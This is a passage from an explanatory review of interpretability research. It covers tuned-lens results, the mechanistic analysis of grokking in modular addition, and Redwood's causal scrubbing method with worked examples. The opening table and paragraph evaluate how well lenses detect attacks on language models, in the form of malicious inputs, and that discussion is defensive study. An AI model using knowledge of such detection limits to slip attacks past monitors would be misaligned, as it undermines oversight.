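| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 43.5% → 24.7% |
| BoolQ | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 67.1% → 0.0% |
| MC TACO | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.40 → 0.06 (F1 score) |
| MNLI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 54.3% → 0.0% |
| QNLI | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 54.3% → 0.0% |
| QQP | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 60.7% → 6.5% |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 95.5% → 62.6% |
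| SST-2 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 82.9% → 49.1% |

The tuned lens scored perfectly on five datasets and usually did much better than the logit lens. But the authors acknowledge that it beat the baseline on only one dataset and lost to it on two. They suggest combining the approaches, since the baseline uses detailed information from a single layer and the lens uses limited information from every layer. The table gives little reason to train a lens just to catch attacks. The attack also had nearly the same wording every time, so the perfect scores don't show that either method would catch a differently worded one.

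### Difficult questions, misleading examples and weights

The lens was more clearly useful for measuring how hard a question is for a model. The paper defined a question's **prediction depth** as the number of layers after which the model's top answer stops changing. If the lens shows B up to layer 20 and A from then on, the depth is 20. The paper compared this depth with how late in training Pythia 12B settled on its answer to the same question, using 143 copies of the model saved during training.

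Questions that the model learned late also tended to take more layers. With the tuned lens, the correlation was positive on all 11 datasets reported, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66, and on eight of them it was higher than with the logit lens. The largest gap was on QQP, a set of paired questions, where the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens. With the logit lens, questions learned later therefore appeared to need fewer layers on that dataset.

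Danny Halawi, a co-author, had earlier used the logit lens to study prompts that contain wrongly answered examples. In several models, these examples harmed accuracy less at the middle layers than at the final layer. The tuned lens showed the same pattern in BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, for which the logit lens was too inaccurate. On one dataset, accuracy with misleading examples peaked at about 0.40 to 0.45 in an early layer and fell to chance by the final layer. Halawi and his co-authors also took one tuned lens result as a sign of memorization. After the words "It was the best of times", Pythia 12B's predictions for the rest of Dickens's opening became very confident within a few layers.

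Results on weights were weaker. Many of a transformer's weights write directly into the residual stream, so a lens can decode them into lists of tokens, some of which form recognizable groups such as prepositions or countries. The authors scored each list by how similar its words were. The tuned lens raised the scores for Pythia 125M, but it also raised them for randomly shuffled weights, so the fair comparison is the gap between the scores for real and shuffled weights. The paper describes that gap as consistently larger with the tuned lens, but its own figures show a larger gap for five of the eight kinds of weight tested and a smaller one for three. In preliminary experiments on larger models, both lenses did poorly.

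The authors also used both lenses to choose which MLP weights to switch off in order to make OPT-125M less toxic. Switching off the 20 sets of weights that looked most toxic through the tuned lens cut the share of toxic continuations from 50% to 39%, compared with a drop to 43% with the logit lens, and perplexity barely rose. The same procedure had no significant effect on four other models.

### A preprint without a named venue

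The arXiv versions of *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* date from March 2023 to November 2025, but the paper's main claims appear to have changed little. FAR AI's page for the paper, dated 14 March 2023, has the same abstract as the fifth arXiv version, except for the form of the link to the code. Unless FAR AI has updated the page since, the claim that the lens detects malicious inputs "with high accuracy" was in the abstract from the start. The abstract still does not mention that a simpler baseline did about as well.

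The fifth version still contains several minor errors. The text mentions twelve datasets for the study of difficulty, but the results cover eleven. Two kinds of attention weights have identical scores to four decimal places under both lenses, which looks like a copying error. The reference list still gives Halawi's earlier paper as under review for ICLR 2023, and the authors promise in the discussion to release trained lenses for common models, which the software can already download. None of this affects the main results, but it suggests that the authors did not reread the whole text at each revision.

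Neither FAR AI's page nor EleutherAI's lists a conference or journal for the paper. The citation they supply with the software gives the journal as "to appear", and FAR AI cites the work as an arXiv preprint, which it seems to have remained. No public review links any of its revisions to a reviewer's request. The authors acknowledge only one outside influence on the paper's ideas, their discussions with nostalgebraist.

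## The grokking analysis, from forum post to ICLR paper

The logit lens and tuned lens show what a model's middle layers seem to predict, but not how the model computes it. In August 2022, Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum posted a much fuller explanation of a very small transformer on the Alignment Forum. The transformer had learned to add numbers modulo 113, and Nanda worked out its procedure from the weights. He then used the procedure to follow the network through training, including when it suddenly began to solve problems it had not seen. The expanded version, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), appeared as a preprint in January 2023 and at ICLR the same year.

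### Memorizing first, generalizing later

In **grokking**, a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later in training starts to answer correctly on new ones. In 2022, OpenAI researchers reported it in small transformers trained on arithmetic and similar tasks.

Adding modulo 113 means dividing the sum by 113 and keeping the remainder, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Nanda's network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs, about 3,830, and was tested on the rest. It soon got every training pair right, but its test accuracy stayed low for around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) before rising to nearly 100%.

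The network has one layer, with a residual stream of 128 numbers, four attention heads (units that move information between positions) and 512 MLP neurons. It has no normalization step, which simplifies the algebra. The input is *a*, *b* and an equals sign, and the network gives its answer at the equals sign. Training included strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

### Addition as rotation

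The network in effect places each number on a circle, like the hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 o'clock is at 270 degrees, and adding 5 hours turns the hand another 150 degrees. The total is 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. A full turn brings the hand back to the same position, so there is no need for a separate step to subtract 12.

For addition modulo 113, each step of 1 turns the hand by an angle w = 2πk/113. The whole number k, the frequency, is how many times the hand goes round as the input runs from 0 to 113. The embedding supplies the sine and cosine of wa and wb. The attention and MLP parts then combine them according to two standard identities:

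cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, the output weights compute a score for each candidate answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score is largest, at 1, when c is the right answer. To add 9 and 5 on the clock, start with their coordinates: 9 has cosine 0 and sine −1, and 5 has cosine −0.87 and sine 0.5. The identities give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87, the position of 2 o'clock. Candidate 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

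The first and last steps are linear, so a network can do each with a single matrix. Multiplying sines by cosines is harder. Two of the attention heads do part of it, since attention multiplies one quantity by another, while the other two mostly amplify the waves. The MLP neurons also do some of the multiplication, which surprised Nanda because they have no explicit multiplication operation and only approximate it.

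A single frequency would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, and the right answer scores 1. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so its total over the two waves is 0.008, compared with 2 for the right answer. The network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds their waves with different weights.

### How well the explanation fits

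The first clue was that almost everything inside the network was periodic. Nanda applied a Fourier transform to the embedding, which rewrites its numbers as sums of waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were substantially present, and later parts of the network used five of those. A sum of the five predicted cosine waves accounts for 95% of the variance in the logits. A formula with a single frequency describes 433 of the 512 neurons well.

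Ablations gave stronger evidence. The intact network had a test loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. When the researchers deleted every wave from the logits except those at the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, so the deleted waves had been slightly harmful. When they instead deleted the ten directions in the MLP's activations that carry the key sines and cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among the 113 answers.

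This explanation of a trained network is unusually complete, but "fully reverse engineer", the phrase in both the post and the paper, is a little strong. The remaining 79 neurons don't fit the single-frequency formula as well, and Nanda later wrote that some details of the model were never fully understood.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Test accuracy can't show whether the network was making progress before it grokked, so Nanda measured the two solutions separately by removing one or the other from the logits at each training checkpoint.

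For any candidate answer, the logits over all pairs of inputs form a 113 × 113 table. A two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites the table as a sum of 12,769 components. To calculate **restricted loss**, the researchers keep the constant and the 20 components that make up cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) at the five key frequencies, set the rest to zero, and compute the loss. This shows how well the network would do with the rotation method alone.

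To compute **excluded loss**, they remove only the key frequencies and measure the loss on the training data. Memorized answers should be spread over thousands of components, so removing a few should hardly affect them, but the rotation method depends entirely on those few. A rise in excluded loss means the network has come to rely on rotation even for examples it had already memorized.

An example with invented numbers shows why this can reveal a change that doesn't appear in ordinary loss. Suppose memorization and rotation each raise the right answer's logit above the other 112, and their contributions always add up to 8 on a training pair. On an unseen pair, memorization instead raises a wrong answer's logit by the same amount.

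| Boost from memorization | Boost from rotation | Training loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Unseen pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 4.73 | wrong |
| 5 | 3 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 1.88 | wrong |
| 0 | 8 | 0.04 | 4.73 | 0.04 | right |

The training loss stays constant, and the answer to the unseen pair changes only once rotation outweighs memorization. The other two measures have already changed by the second row.

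In the real network, Nanda and colleagues divided training into three phases, followed by a stable period:

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | high | falls | high | rises |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | rises | starts to fall | falls |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | levels off | keeps falling | falls sharply |

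The sudden improvement on unseen pairs therefore comes in the last phase, when weight decay removes the memorized answers that had been interfering with a mostly finished circuit. This rules out the idea that the network moves at random among equally good solutions until it finds one that generalizes.

The measures are limited in practice because they rely on key frequencies that the researchers took from the finished network. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, researchers usually derive progress measures at the end of training and then apply them to earlier stages. As a partial workaround, Nanda and colleagues suggest computing excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the highest value. They say they still cannot predict when a network will grok.

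### Why the network switches

According to the post, memorizing needs more weight with every extra training example, while the rotation method needs the same amount however many there are. With enough examples, weight decay therefore favours the rotation method. Memorization still comes first because its parts are useful immediately, whereas the parts of the rotation circuit help little until they all work together.

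A commenter asked why training would strengthen a rotation circuit that was still too weak to be useful. Nanda replied that the network seemed to weaken its memorized answers at the same time, but that he hadn't looked closely enough to be confident. The post suggests that even a partial pattern can reduce how much a network has to memorize. Learning that a + b equals b + a, for instance, halves that amount.

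Another commenter, dsj, argued that the sudden jump was an artefact of AdamW, the optimizer Nanda used. AdamW adjusts all weights at similar speeds, so it might build up many memorizing weights and leave weight decay to remove them later. dsj withdrew the argument in January 2023, after a small simulation in which AdamW either favoured the general solution from the start or treated the general and memorizing solutions alike, and never produced a delayed switch.

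The paper's experiments mostly support the role of weight decay and the amount of data in grokking. Without weight decay or another form of regularization (a pressure towards simpler solutions), the network didn't grok, and its excluded loss didn't rise. With modulus 53, there are only about 840 training pairs, which are easy to memorize, and the network generalized only after the researchers raised weight decay from 1 to 5. With modulus 401, there are about 48,000 pairs, and the network generalized at once, without grokking. This result contradicts the main text's claim that grokking occurs consistently for other prime moduli. The appendix also seems to contain a mix-up, since it states that less weight decay slows grokking but gives about 3,000 epochs for the weakest setting and 20,000 for the strongest.

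### What changed between post and paper

Lawrence Chan and Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, and Jess Smith, an independent researcher, joined as authors for the paper. Its statement of contributions shows who made several of the changes. Steinhardt suggested presenting the work in terms of progress measures. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) traces that idea to earlier work by Barak and colleagues on a different learning problem. Chan added a measure of how few frequencies the weights use, tested the analysis on other networks, and did much of the framing and technical writing. Smith ran grokking experiments with other random seeds and architectures. Lieberum had found the minimal one-layer setup and first noticed the periodic activations.

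The main argument changed with the framing. Nanda's most important claim in the post was that grokking comes from **phase changes**, abrupt gains in a particular ability during training. He showed phase changes in small tasks besides modular addition, such as adding five-digit numbers, where each digit of the answer had its own. He also speculated that the smooth loss curves of large models are sums of many phase changes. The paper concentrates on modular addition and moves the other tasks and much of the speculation to appendices.

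The post already used both measures, but the details differed. It called restricted loss "trig loss". Its excluded loss removed one frequency at a time, while the paper's main version removes all the key frequencies together and puts the separate curves in an appendix. The post also divided training differently. Its generalization stage, in which the rotation circuit itself improved abruptly, ran from epoch 8,000 to 12,000 and overlapped with a cleanup stage from 9,000 to 13,000. The paper emphasizes gradual growth before the jump, though its own plot of restricted loss still bends sharply when grokking begins. This suggests that the circuit was well developed but unfinished before test loss fell.

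Some ablations were in the post too, including a test in which an approximation to the logits did better than the logits themselves. The paper adds more and tests each part of the explanation in turn. It also checks whether the result holds for other networks, which the post had left as future work:

- Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, learned the same method with three or four key frequencies each. All had memorized the training data by about epoch 1,400 but grokked at different times.
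- Networks trained on 30% to 50% of the pairs grokked. With 60% or more they generalized immediately, and with 10% or 20% they had not generalized after 40,000 epochs.
- Two-layer transformers also learned a version of the method, though sudden spikes in their loss complicated the picture.
- Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, could replace weight decay, but the embeddings of those networks didn't concentrate on a few frequencies.

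According to the paper, every network trained with weight decay that generalized used some variant of the rotation method, but the fit was sometimes looser. For a network trained on 80% of the pairs, the predicted waves explained 64% of the variance in the logits.

ICLR selected *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* for an oral presentation and labelled it "notable top 25%". The paper has 11 replies on OpenReview. Nanda later wrote that submitting to ICLR had made the writing, ideas and experiments much better and clearer, largely thanks to Chan. He didn't name a change that a reviewer had asked for. The tests with other seeds and other forms of regularization may not have come from reviewers, since he had already listed them as future directions in the post. The one drawback he attributed to the process was that some of his more interesting speculation moved to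 an appendix.

### Two refusals from arXiv

Before the paper, Nanda tried to put the post itself on arXiv. A forum post that August had argued that much of the research on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum belonged on arXiv, because papers there are easier to find through Google Scholar, collect citations and reach researchers outside the forums. The grokking analysis was one of its examples. In a comment, Nanda quoted the claim that submitting could be as easy as turning a post into a PDF and might take less than an hour.

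Nanda printed his post to PDF and submitted it. arXiv's moderators refused it because they don't accept the content type "Blog post". He said he was paying someone about $200 to convert it to LaTeX, the typesetting system most papers in the field use. arXiv refused that version too, this time without an explanation. Nanda concluded that posting to arXiv was harder than the forum post had suggested, though perhaps still worth it. That post's author later softened the advice and added that arXiv might refuse even a well-formatted piece.

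After the first refusal, one commenter blamed formatting and reported that Tom Dietterich, an arXiv moderator, apparently thought well of the content. The post's author agreed. The second refusal suggests that formatting wasn't the whole explanation, although a blog post in LaTeX may still read like a blog post. The version that arXiv accepted in January had a new structure, more experiments and three more authors, so its acceptance doesn't show why the earlier submissions were refused.

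Commenters also disagreed about how much forum writing should go to arXiv. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, suggested leaving out anything that took less than about 300 hours, to avoid annoying the moderators or filling the site with half-formed ideas. David Manheim replied with a counterexample, a paper on Goodhart's law (a measure tends to stop working once it becomes a target). The original post had taken far less than 300 hours, and turning it into a paper took about another hundred. Another commenter saw little benefit beyond status, since forum posts are easy to find and more convenient to read than PDFs.

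One participant claimed that arXiv was hostile to independent researchers without a doctorate, but Manheim had submitted without an affiliation and had no trouble. David Holmes, who had 28 papers on arXiv, had never had a problem with moderation. He advised using an academic email address, submitting LaTeX files and choosing few subject categories. But arXiv rejected a PDF of a series of posts on brain-like AI, and its author could only guess whether the layout, casual tone or unusual subject was to blame.

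### Other algorithms and a 2026 audit

Later work has largely kept the finding that a generalizing circuit grows before test accuracy jumps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents grokking as the most complete demonstration of progress measures. It describes a theory by Varma and colleagues (2023), in which the memorizing and generalizing circuits compete and weight decay favours the more efficient one. The theory is close to Nanda's explanation, but it also predicted new effects, which experiments then confirmed. One is "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalized goes back to memorizing after further training on too little data.

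The algorithm is less universal than the paper's checks suggested. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues showed that networks can solve modular addition in more than one way. The "clock" method is the rotation method described here, while the "pizza" method starts from the average of the two inputs' positions on the circle. Periodic embeddings alone therefore don't show which method a network uses. Grokking also doesn't depend on attention. *Beyond Progress Measures* cites several studies that found it in networks other than transformers.

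Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, questions some researchers' practice of summarizing a network by the effective rank of its embedding at the moment of grokking. Effective rank is roughly the number of directions the embedding makes substantial use of. On modular arithmetic, Truong found that this rank kept falling for more than 10,000 steps after grokking. The rank at grokking was three to five times its final value in simple networks without attention, and 1.3 to 1.5 times in a transformer.

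The audit doesn't test restricted or excluded loss, and Truong doesn't claim that any particular study drew a wrong conclusion. Nanda and colleagues were less exposed to the problem because they tracked their measures throughout training and took the key frequencies from a network trained long past grokking. Using a network without normalization may also have helped. In Truong's comparison, a transformer without normalization had completed 87% of its compression by the time it grokked, compared with 25% when Truong added normalization. Truong also cites a study by Sivasankar in which a measure of Fourier structure settled an average of about 1,700 steps before grokking, which fits the three-phase account.

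Even after a long run, a network may not have reached its final state. Truong cites work by Prakash and Martin in which test accuracy fell back to chance long after grokking. A much smaller change occurred late in Nanda's own run, at about epoch 43,000, when the network began attending to the equals sign and its test loss rose slightly. He could not explain this, and analyzed the network as it was before the change.

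## How causal scrubbing tests an explanation

Nanda and colleagues tested their account of modular addition with ablations designed for that one network. In December 2022, eight researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, posted a general procedure for testing explanations on the Alignment Forum. *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) explains how to identify which activations should be interchangeable if an explanation is true, swap them all at once, and measure how much worse the model's predictions become.

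### A hypothesis in three parts

To use the method, researchers choose a dataset and a behaviour to explain, usually the model's low average loss on that dataset. Their hypothesis has three parts:

- G is the model as a **computational graph**, in which each node is a calculation and each arrow passes the result of one calculation to another. The calculation of the loss belongs to the graph too.
- I is the interpretation, a simpler graph. Its nodes compute features of the input that a person can understand, such as whether the first number is greater than 3.
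- c is a correspondence that matches every node of I with a different node of G. Where I has an arrow between two nodes, G must have one between their counterparts.

Suppose the hypothesis matches a node of G with "the first number is greater than 3". That node's activation should then carry this information and nothing else that matters for the behaviour. Nodes of G without a counterpart in I should not affect the behaviour.

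Researchers can redraw the model first, provided the new graph gives the same output for every input. For example, they may split a layer into its separate attention heads. They can also split an activation into a predicted value and an error:

activation = prediction + (activation − prediction)

The hypothesis can then be that only the prediction matters. If so, replacing the error with the error from another input should not hurt the model's performance. An earlier draft paper, *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, mistakenly treated the error as the important part. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* has the corrected version.

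### Working back from the output

Causal scrubbing starts at the output and works back to the input:

1. Draw a reference input at random from the dataset and keep its label, which is the correct answer for this run.
2. Starting from the loss, go to each node that feeds into the current one.
3. If that node has a counterpart in the interpretation, draw a new input at random from all those that agree with the current reference on the counterpart's feature. The new input becomes the reference for this node, and the procedure repeats from step 2 for the nodes that feed into it.
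4. If the node has no counterpart, compute it on an input drawn at random from the whole dataset.
5. On reaching the model's input, use the current reference there.
6. Compute the output from all these values, and record the loss on the label from step 1.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) uses the example of a node that supposedly detects whether a number is even. Step 3 can replace the node's activation on one even number with its activation on any other. The scrubbed loss is the average loss over many runs, and a true hypothesis should leave the loss unchanged.

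An ordinary network runs on one input at a time, but causal scrubbing often needs several. An early node may feed two later ones that supposedly carry different features, so each later node needs the early node's value on a different input. Redwood solves this with **treeification**, copying every shared node, including the input, until each path from input to output has its own copy. The treeified model gives exactly the original output when all the copies of the input are the same, but each path can also run on a different text.

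The number of paths can grow quickly. With ten layers of two nodes, each connected to both nodes in the next layer, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths. The team confirmed in the comments that the computation required can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation.

Step 4 doesn't specify how many random inputs to draw. By default, Redwood uses one random input for all the unimportant nodes that feed the same node, and a separate one for those that feed a different node. Drawing more inputs independently tests a stronger claim because it permits more swaps. But if every node had its own input, later parts of the model would receive combinations of values that never occur together, which alone might raise the loss.

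### An example with three bits

Suppose a model receives three bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The right answer is "yes" if the first or second bit is 1, and "no" otherwise. Node A copies the first bit, B the second and C the third. A final node ignores C and assigns 90% probability to "yes" if A or B is 1, and to "no" otherwise. The model therefore always assigns 90% probability to the right answer, for a loss of 0.105. If scrubbing reduces that probability to 10%, the loss is 2.303.

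In the correct hypothesis, A carries the first bit, B carries the second, the final node carries whether either bit is 1, and C doesn't matter. For the reference input (1, 0, 1), the answer is "yes", so the procedure draws another input with the answer "yes" for the final node, say (0, 1, 0). A's value can then come from any input with the same first bit as (0, 1, 0), such as (0, 0, 1), so A is 0. B's value can come from any input with the same second bit as (0, 1, 0), such as (1, 1, 1), so B is 1. C's value can come from any input. The final node receives a 0 and a 1 and still favours "yes". Every other draw also preserves the right answer, so the loss stays at 0.105.

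Now suppose the hypothesis is that the final node carries only the first bit, which it gets from A, and that B and C don't matter. For the reference (0, 1, 0), the answer is "yes". The procedure might draw (0, 0, 1) for the final node and (0, 1, 1) for A, so A is 0. B and C share a random input, say (1, 0, 1), so B is also 0. The final node favours "no", and the loss is 2.303. This error occurs when the first bit is 0 and the random second bit differs from the real one. Each condition holds half the time, so a quarter of the answers are wrong, and the average loss is 0.75 × 0.105 + 0.25 × 2.303 = 0.655.

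Redwood converts such losses into a percentage:

loss recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) ÷ (baseline loss − original loss)

The usual baseline is the loss after shuffling the model's outputs among the inputs. In the example, shuffling makes three-eighths of the answers wrong and gives a loss of 0.929. The wrong hypothesis therefore recovers (0.929 − 0.655) ÷ (0.929 − 0.105), or 33%, of the loss. The table adds another false hypothesis, in which B matters but carries the third bit.

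| Hypothesis | Share of wrong answers | Loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carries the first bit, B the second | 0 | 0.105 | 100% |
| A carries the first bit, B doesn't matter | 1/4 | 0.655 | 33% |
| A carries the first bit, B the third | 1/3 | 0.838 | 11% |
| Shuffled outputs | 3/8 | 0.929 | 0% |

A score of 0% corresponds to shuffling the model's outputs among inputs, which does worse than ignoring the input because the shuffled predictions are still confident. A model that always gave "yes" a probability of 75% would have a loss of 0.562 and score 45%, more than either false hypothesis. Redwood chose the shuffled baseline because the aim is to explain why the model makes its particular guesses. The percentage can also be negative or exceed 100%, and Redwood advises in the appendix against reading much into it as a fraction.

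A high score means little if the hypothesis is vague. A hypothesis that treats the whole three-bit model as one node carrying the right answer also scores 100%, because it only allows swaps between inputs with the same answer. Researchers therefore have to make a hypothesis more specific while trying to keep its score high.

### Induction heads in a two-layer model

**Induction heads** are attention heads that help a model continue repeated text. Suppose a passage mentions "Dursley", which the model splits into " D", "urs" and "ley", and later reaches "Mrs. Durs". An induction head at the second "urs" attends to "ley", the token that followed the first "urs", and makes the model more likely to predict it.

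An attention head computes a query at the current position and a key at each position it can attend to. The better a key matches the query, the more the head copies from that position. The copied information is called the value. In the standard account of induction, a head in an earlier layer first copies each token's identity to the next position, so that the key at "ley" contains "urs". The query at the second "urs" matches that key, and the induction head copies "ley".

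In *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, the Redwood team tested this account on a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. They number layers and heads from zero, so head 0.0 is the first head in the first layer. They used attention patterns to identify 0.0 as the head that copies from the previous token, and 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads. They first hypothesized that the induction heads' queries and values depend only on token embeddings, and their keys only on what head 0.0 copies from the previous position.

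The team measured the loss only after tokens where repetition tends to help predict what comes next. As a baseline, they ran just the two induction heads on a different text, a narrower change than shuffling the outputs. This raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and the percentages are shares of that 0.053 gap. The first hypothesis recovered 35% of it, for a loss of about 0.194.

| Hypothesis | Query alone | Key alone | Value alone | All together |
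|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Add the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Let the query and key use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Leave four first-layer heads intact for the query and key | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. Simplify three of those heads for the query | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| 5. Add exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

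When scored separately, the standard account was weakest on the query, which supposedly needed only the current token but recovered just 51%. One reason was that first-layer heads often attend to the current token, which changes its representation in a predictable way that the induction heads can account for. Including the average effect of this attention, and of attention to the previous token, raised the combined score to 62%. The team then considered that induction heads might respond more strongly when several tokens in a row match, as " D" and "urs" do in the example. Letting the query and key use the current token and the two before it raised the score to 76%.

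The third change came from looking at individual heads. Three first-layer heads, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, often attend to earlier copies of the current token. Averaging over many texts spreads this attention thinly across positions, so the average is a poor substitute for what the heads do in any one text. Leaving these heads and head 0.0 intact raised the score to 91%, but only because the explanation became less specific about how they work.

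For the fourth hypothesis, the team returned to version 2 and used the fact that all copies of a token have the same embedding, so attending to an earlier "Democratic" gives the same result as attending to the current one. They rewrote each of the three heads as the sum of a head that always attends to the current token and an error, then resampled the error. This recovered 86%, the figure in the main post. The 89% in the introduction to the detailed post comes from a later addition, which distinguishes positions where head 0.0 behaves unusually, such as after a quotation mark or "a".

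In every row, the combined score is close to the product of the separate scores. For the standard account, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is 0.36. Three partial explanations that each look tolerable can therefore combine into a poor one, and testing them separately would not reveal this.

The team concluded that the standard account was "quite incorrect" for these heads, but the low score had not surprised them. When they described the test to some researchers who had worked on an earlier paper about induction heads, those researchers guessed the result roughly correctly. The account seems to have been a known simplification whose inaccuracy nobody had measured. Apart from the exceptions in the last row, the experiments tested only which paths matter and did not use step 3 to test what information a path carries.

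### A parenthesis checker

Redwood's other test, which did involve features, used a transformer with three layers of two heads each, trained to decide whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. About 26% of the random strings in the test were balanced. The model classified 99.99% of the strings correctly, with a loss of 0.0003. Shuffling its outputs raised the loss to 4.30.

One way to solve the task is to read the string from right to left, adding 1 for each closing parenthesis and subtracting 1 for each opening one. The string is balanced if the total ends at zero (the count test) and never falls below zero on the way (the horizon test). The string "())(" passes the count test, but its total falls to −1 at the first step, so it fails the horizon test.

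Earlier work on the model had led the team to believe that heads 1.0 and 2.0 carry the result of the count test to the position where the model gives its answer, and that head 2.1 carries the result of the horizon test. To check this, they replaced the outputs of 1.0 and 2.0 with outputs from strings that had the same result on the count test, and replaced the output of 2.1 with output from strings that had the same result on the horizon test. They took everything else that fed directly into the answer from a random string. The hypothesis recovered 88% of the loss.

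The scrubbed model did much worse on balanced strings, with a loss of 1.31 compared with 0.25 on unbalanced ones. Plots of head 2.0's output suggested that the head treated strings beginning with a closing parenthesis as unbalanced, even if they passed the count test. A balanced string could therefore receive activations that indicated imbalance, taken from a string like "))((". Adding "and the first parenthesis is open" to the feature for heads 1.0 and 2.0 cut the loss on balanced strings to 0.65 and raised the score to 93%.

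The team then made the hypothesis more specific, by tracing where the later heads get their information:

| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 carry the count test, 2.1 the horizon test | 0.52 | 88% |
| Same, but 1.0 and 2.0 also check the first parenthesis | 0.30 | 93% |
| Same, and 1.0 and 2.0 depend on a proportion computed by head 0.0 | 0.53 | 88% |
| Second row, and 2.1 combines a separate test at each position | 0.97 | 77% |
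| Same, with a more accurate account of head 0.0's attention | 0.68 | 84% |
| Third and fifth rows combined | 1.22 | 72% |

Head 0.0 roughly computes the proportion of opening parentheses from each position to the end of the string. A proportion of exactly one half at the first parenthesis means the string passes the count test, and a proportion above one half anywhere means it fails the horizon test. The team predicted the head's output from this proportion and resampled the error, which barely changed the score. The head also attends somewhat to earlier parentheses, and correcting for this raised the score for the position-by-position hypothesis from 77% to 84%.

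That hypothesis is especially hard to satisfy, because a sign of failure at any one position can make head 2.1 classify the string as unbalanced. Scrubbing draws each position's activations from a different string, so small inaccuracies accumulate. If each of 40 positions had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 87%. Testing the combined hypothesis in the last row uses up to 51 different strings for a single answer.

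The 72% makes that final result look better than it is. A model that gave every string a 26% chance of being balanced would have a loss of about 0.57, less than half the scrubbed model's 1.22. A team member acknowledged this in the comments and wrote that the post should have included the comparison. They still considered the explanation meaningful, because the scrubbed model was overconfident and would probably beat a constant guess if someone recalibrated its probabilities. That is plausible, but the comment gives no result for a recalibrated model.

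### Compared with removing one component

Chan and colleagues note in their draft that ablating components one at a time shows which of them matter, but generally not what information they carry. In the three-bit example, resampling A or B alone raises the loss to 0.655, and resampling C changes nothing. These results are equally consistent with the correct hypothesis and with the false one in which B carries the third bit. Under causal scrubbing, the correct hypothesis scores 100% and the false one scores 11%.

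A drop in performance is not enough to support even the claim that a component matters. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) recommends that researchers who set a single attention head to zero check exactly what their code removes, use a continuous metric that still has room to change, and compare the result with matched controls on data they did not use to select the head.

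Zeroing can also hide a component's importance. In the draft's hypothetical example, a model normally relies on modules M1 and M2, but because its training randomly switched modules off, it uses M3 whenever M2's output is zero. Zeroing M2 therefore barely raises the loss, and M2 seems unimportant. Resampling instead gives the model M2's output from a different input. That output looks normal, so the model doesn't switch to M3, and the loss rises.

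Causal scrubbing also tests the parts of the network that supposedly matter. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a formal treatment of this family of methods, points out that the method intervenes on every connection in the network, including those within the proposed explanation. In a later review of the post, Buck Shlegeris, one of the Redwood authors, wondered whether something simpler would have been enough, but thought not, because giving a whole explanation a single score seems to require making every intervention at once.

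Causal scrubbing is a hard standard to meet. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained to have few connections so that people can understand them more easily, but its explanations of these models are not fully faithful by this standard. The researchers used mean ablation instead, after finding in early tests that even one of causal scrubbing's two conditions was much harder to satisfy.

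### Limits the authors described

Causal scrubbing swaps a component's activation on one input for its activation on another only if the two inputs agree exactly on the feature the component is thought to track. If that feature is a quantity such as a proportion, the method will not swap the activation at 0.50 for the one at 0.51, although the two should be nearly interchangeable. Its developers thought this was inconsistent with their practice of accepting hypotheses that preserved performance only approximately. They had experimented with a version that gives some swaps more weight than others, but had not settled how to combine two hypotheses in it.

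Causal scrubbing can test a hypothesis only if the dataset contains suitable replacement texts. *Causal Scrubbing* gives the example of a text with a particular first name at three positions and a particular surname at three others. Probably only one text on the web fits that description. The only permitted replacement is then the original text, so the swap changes nothing and the hypothesis isn't tested.

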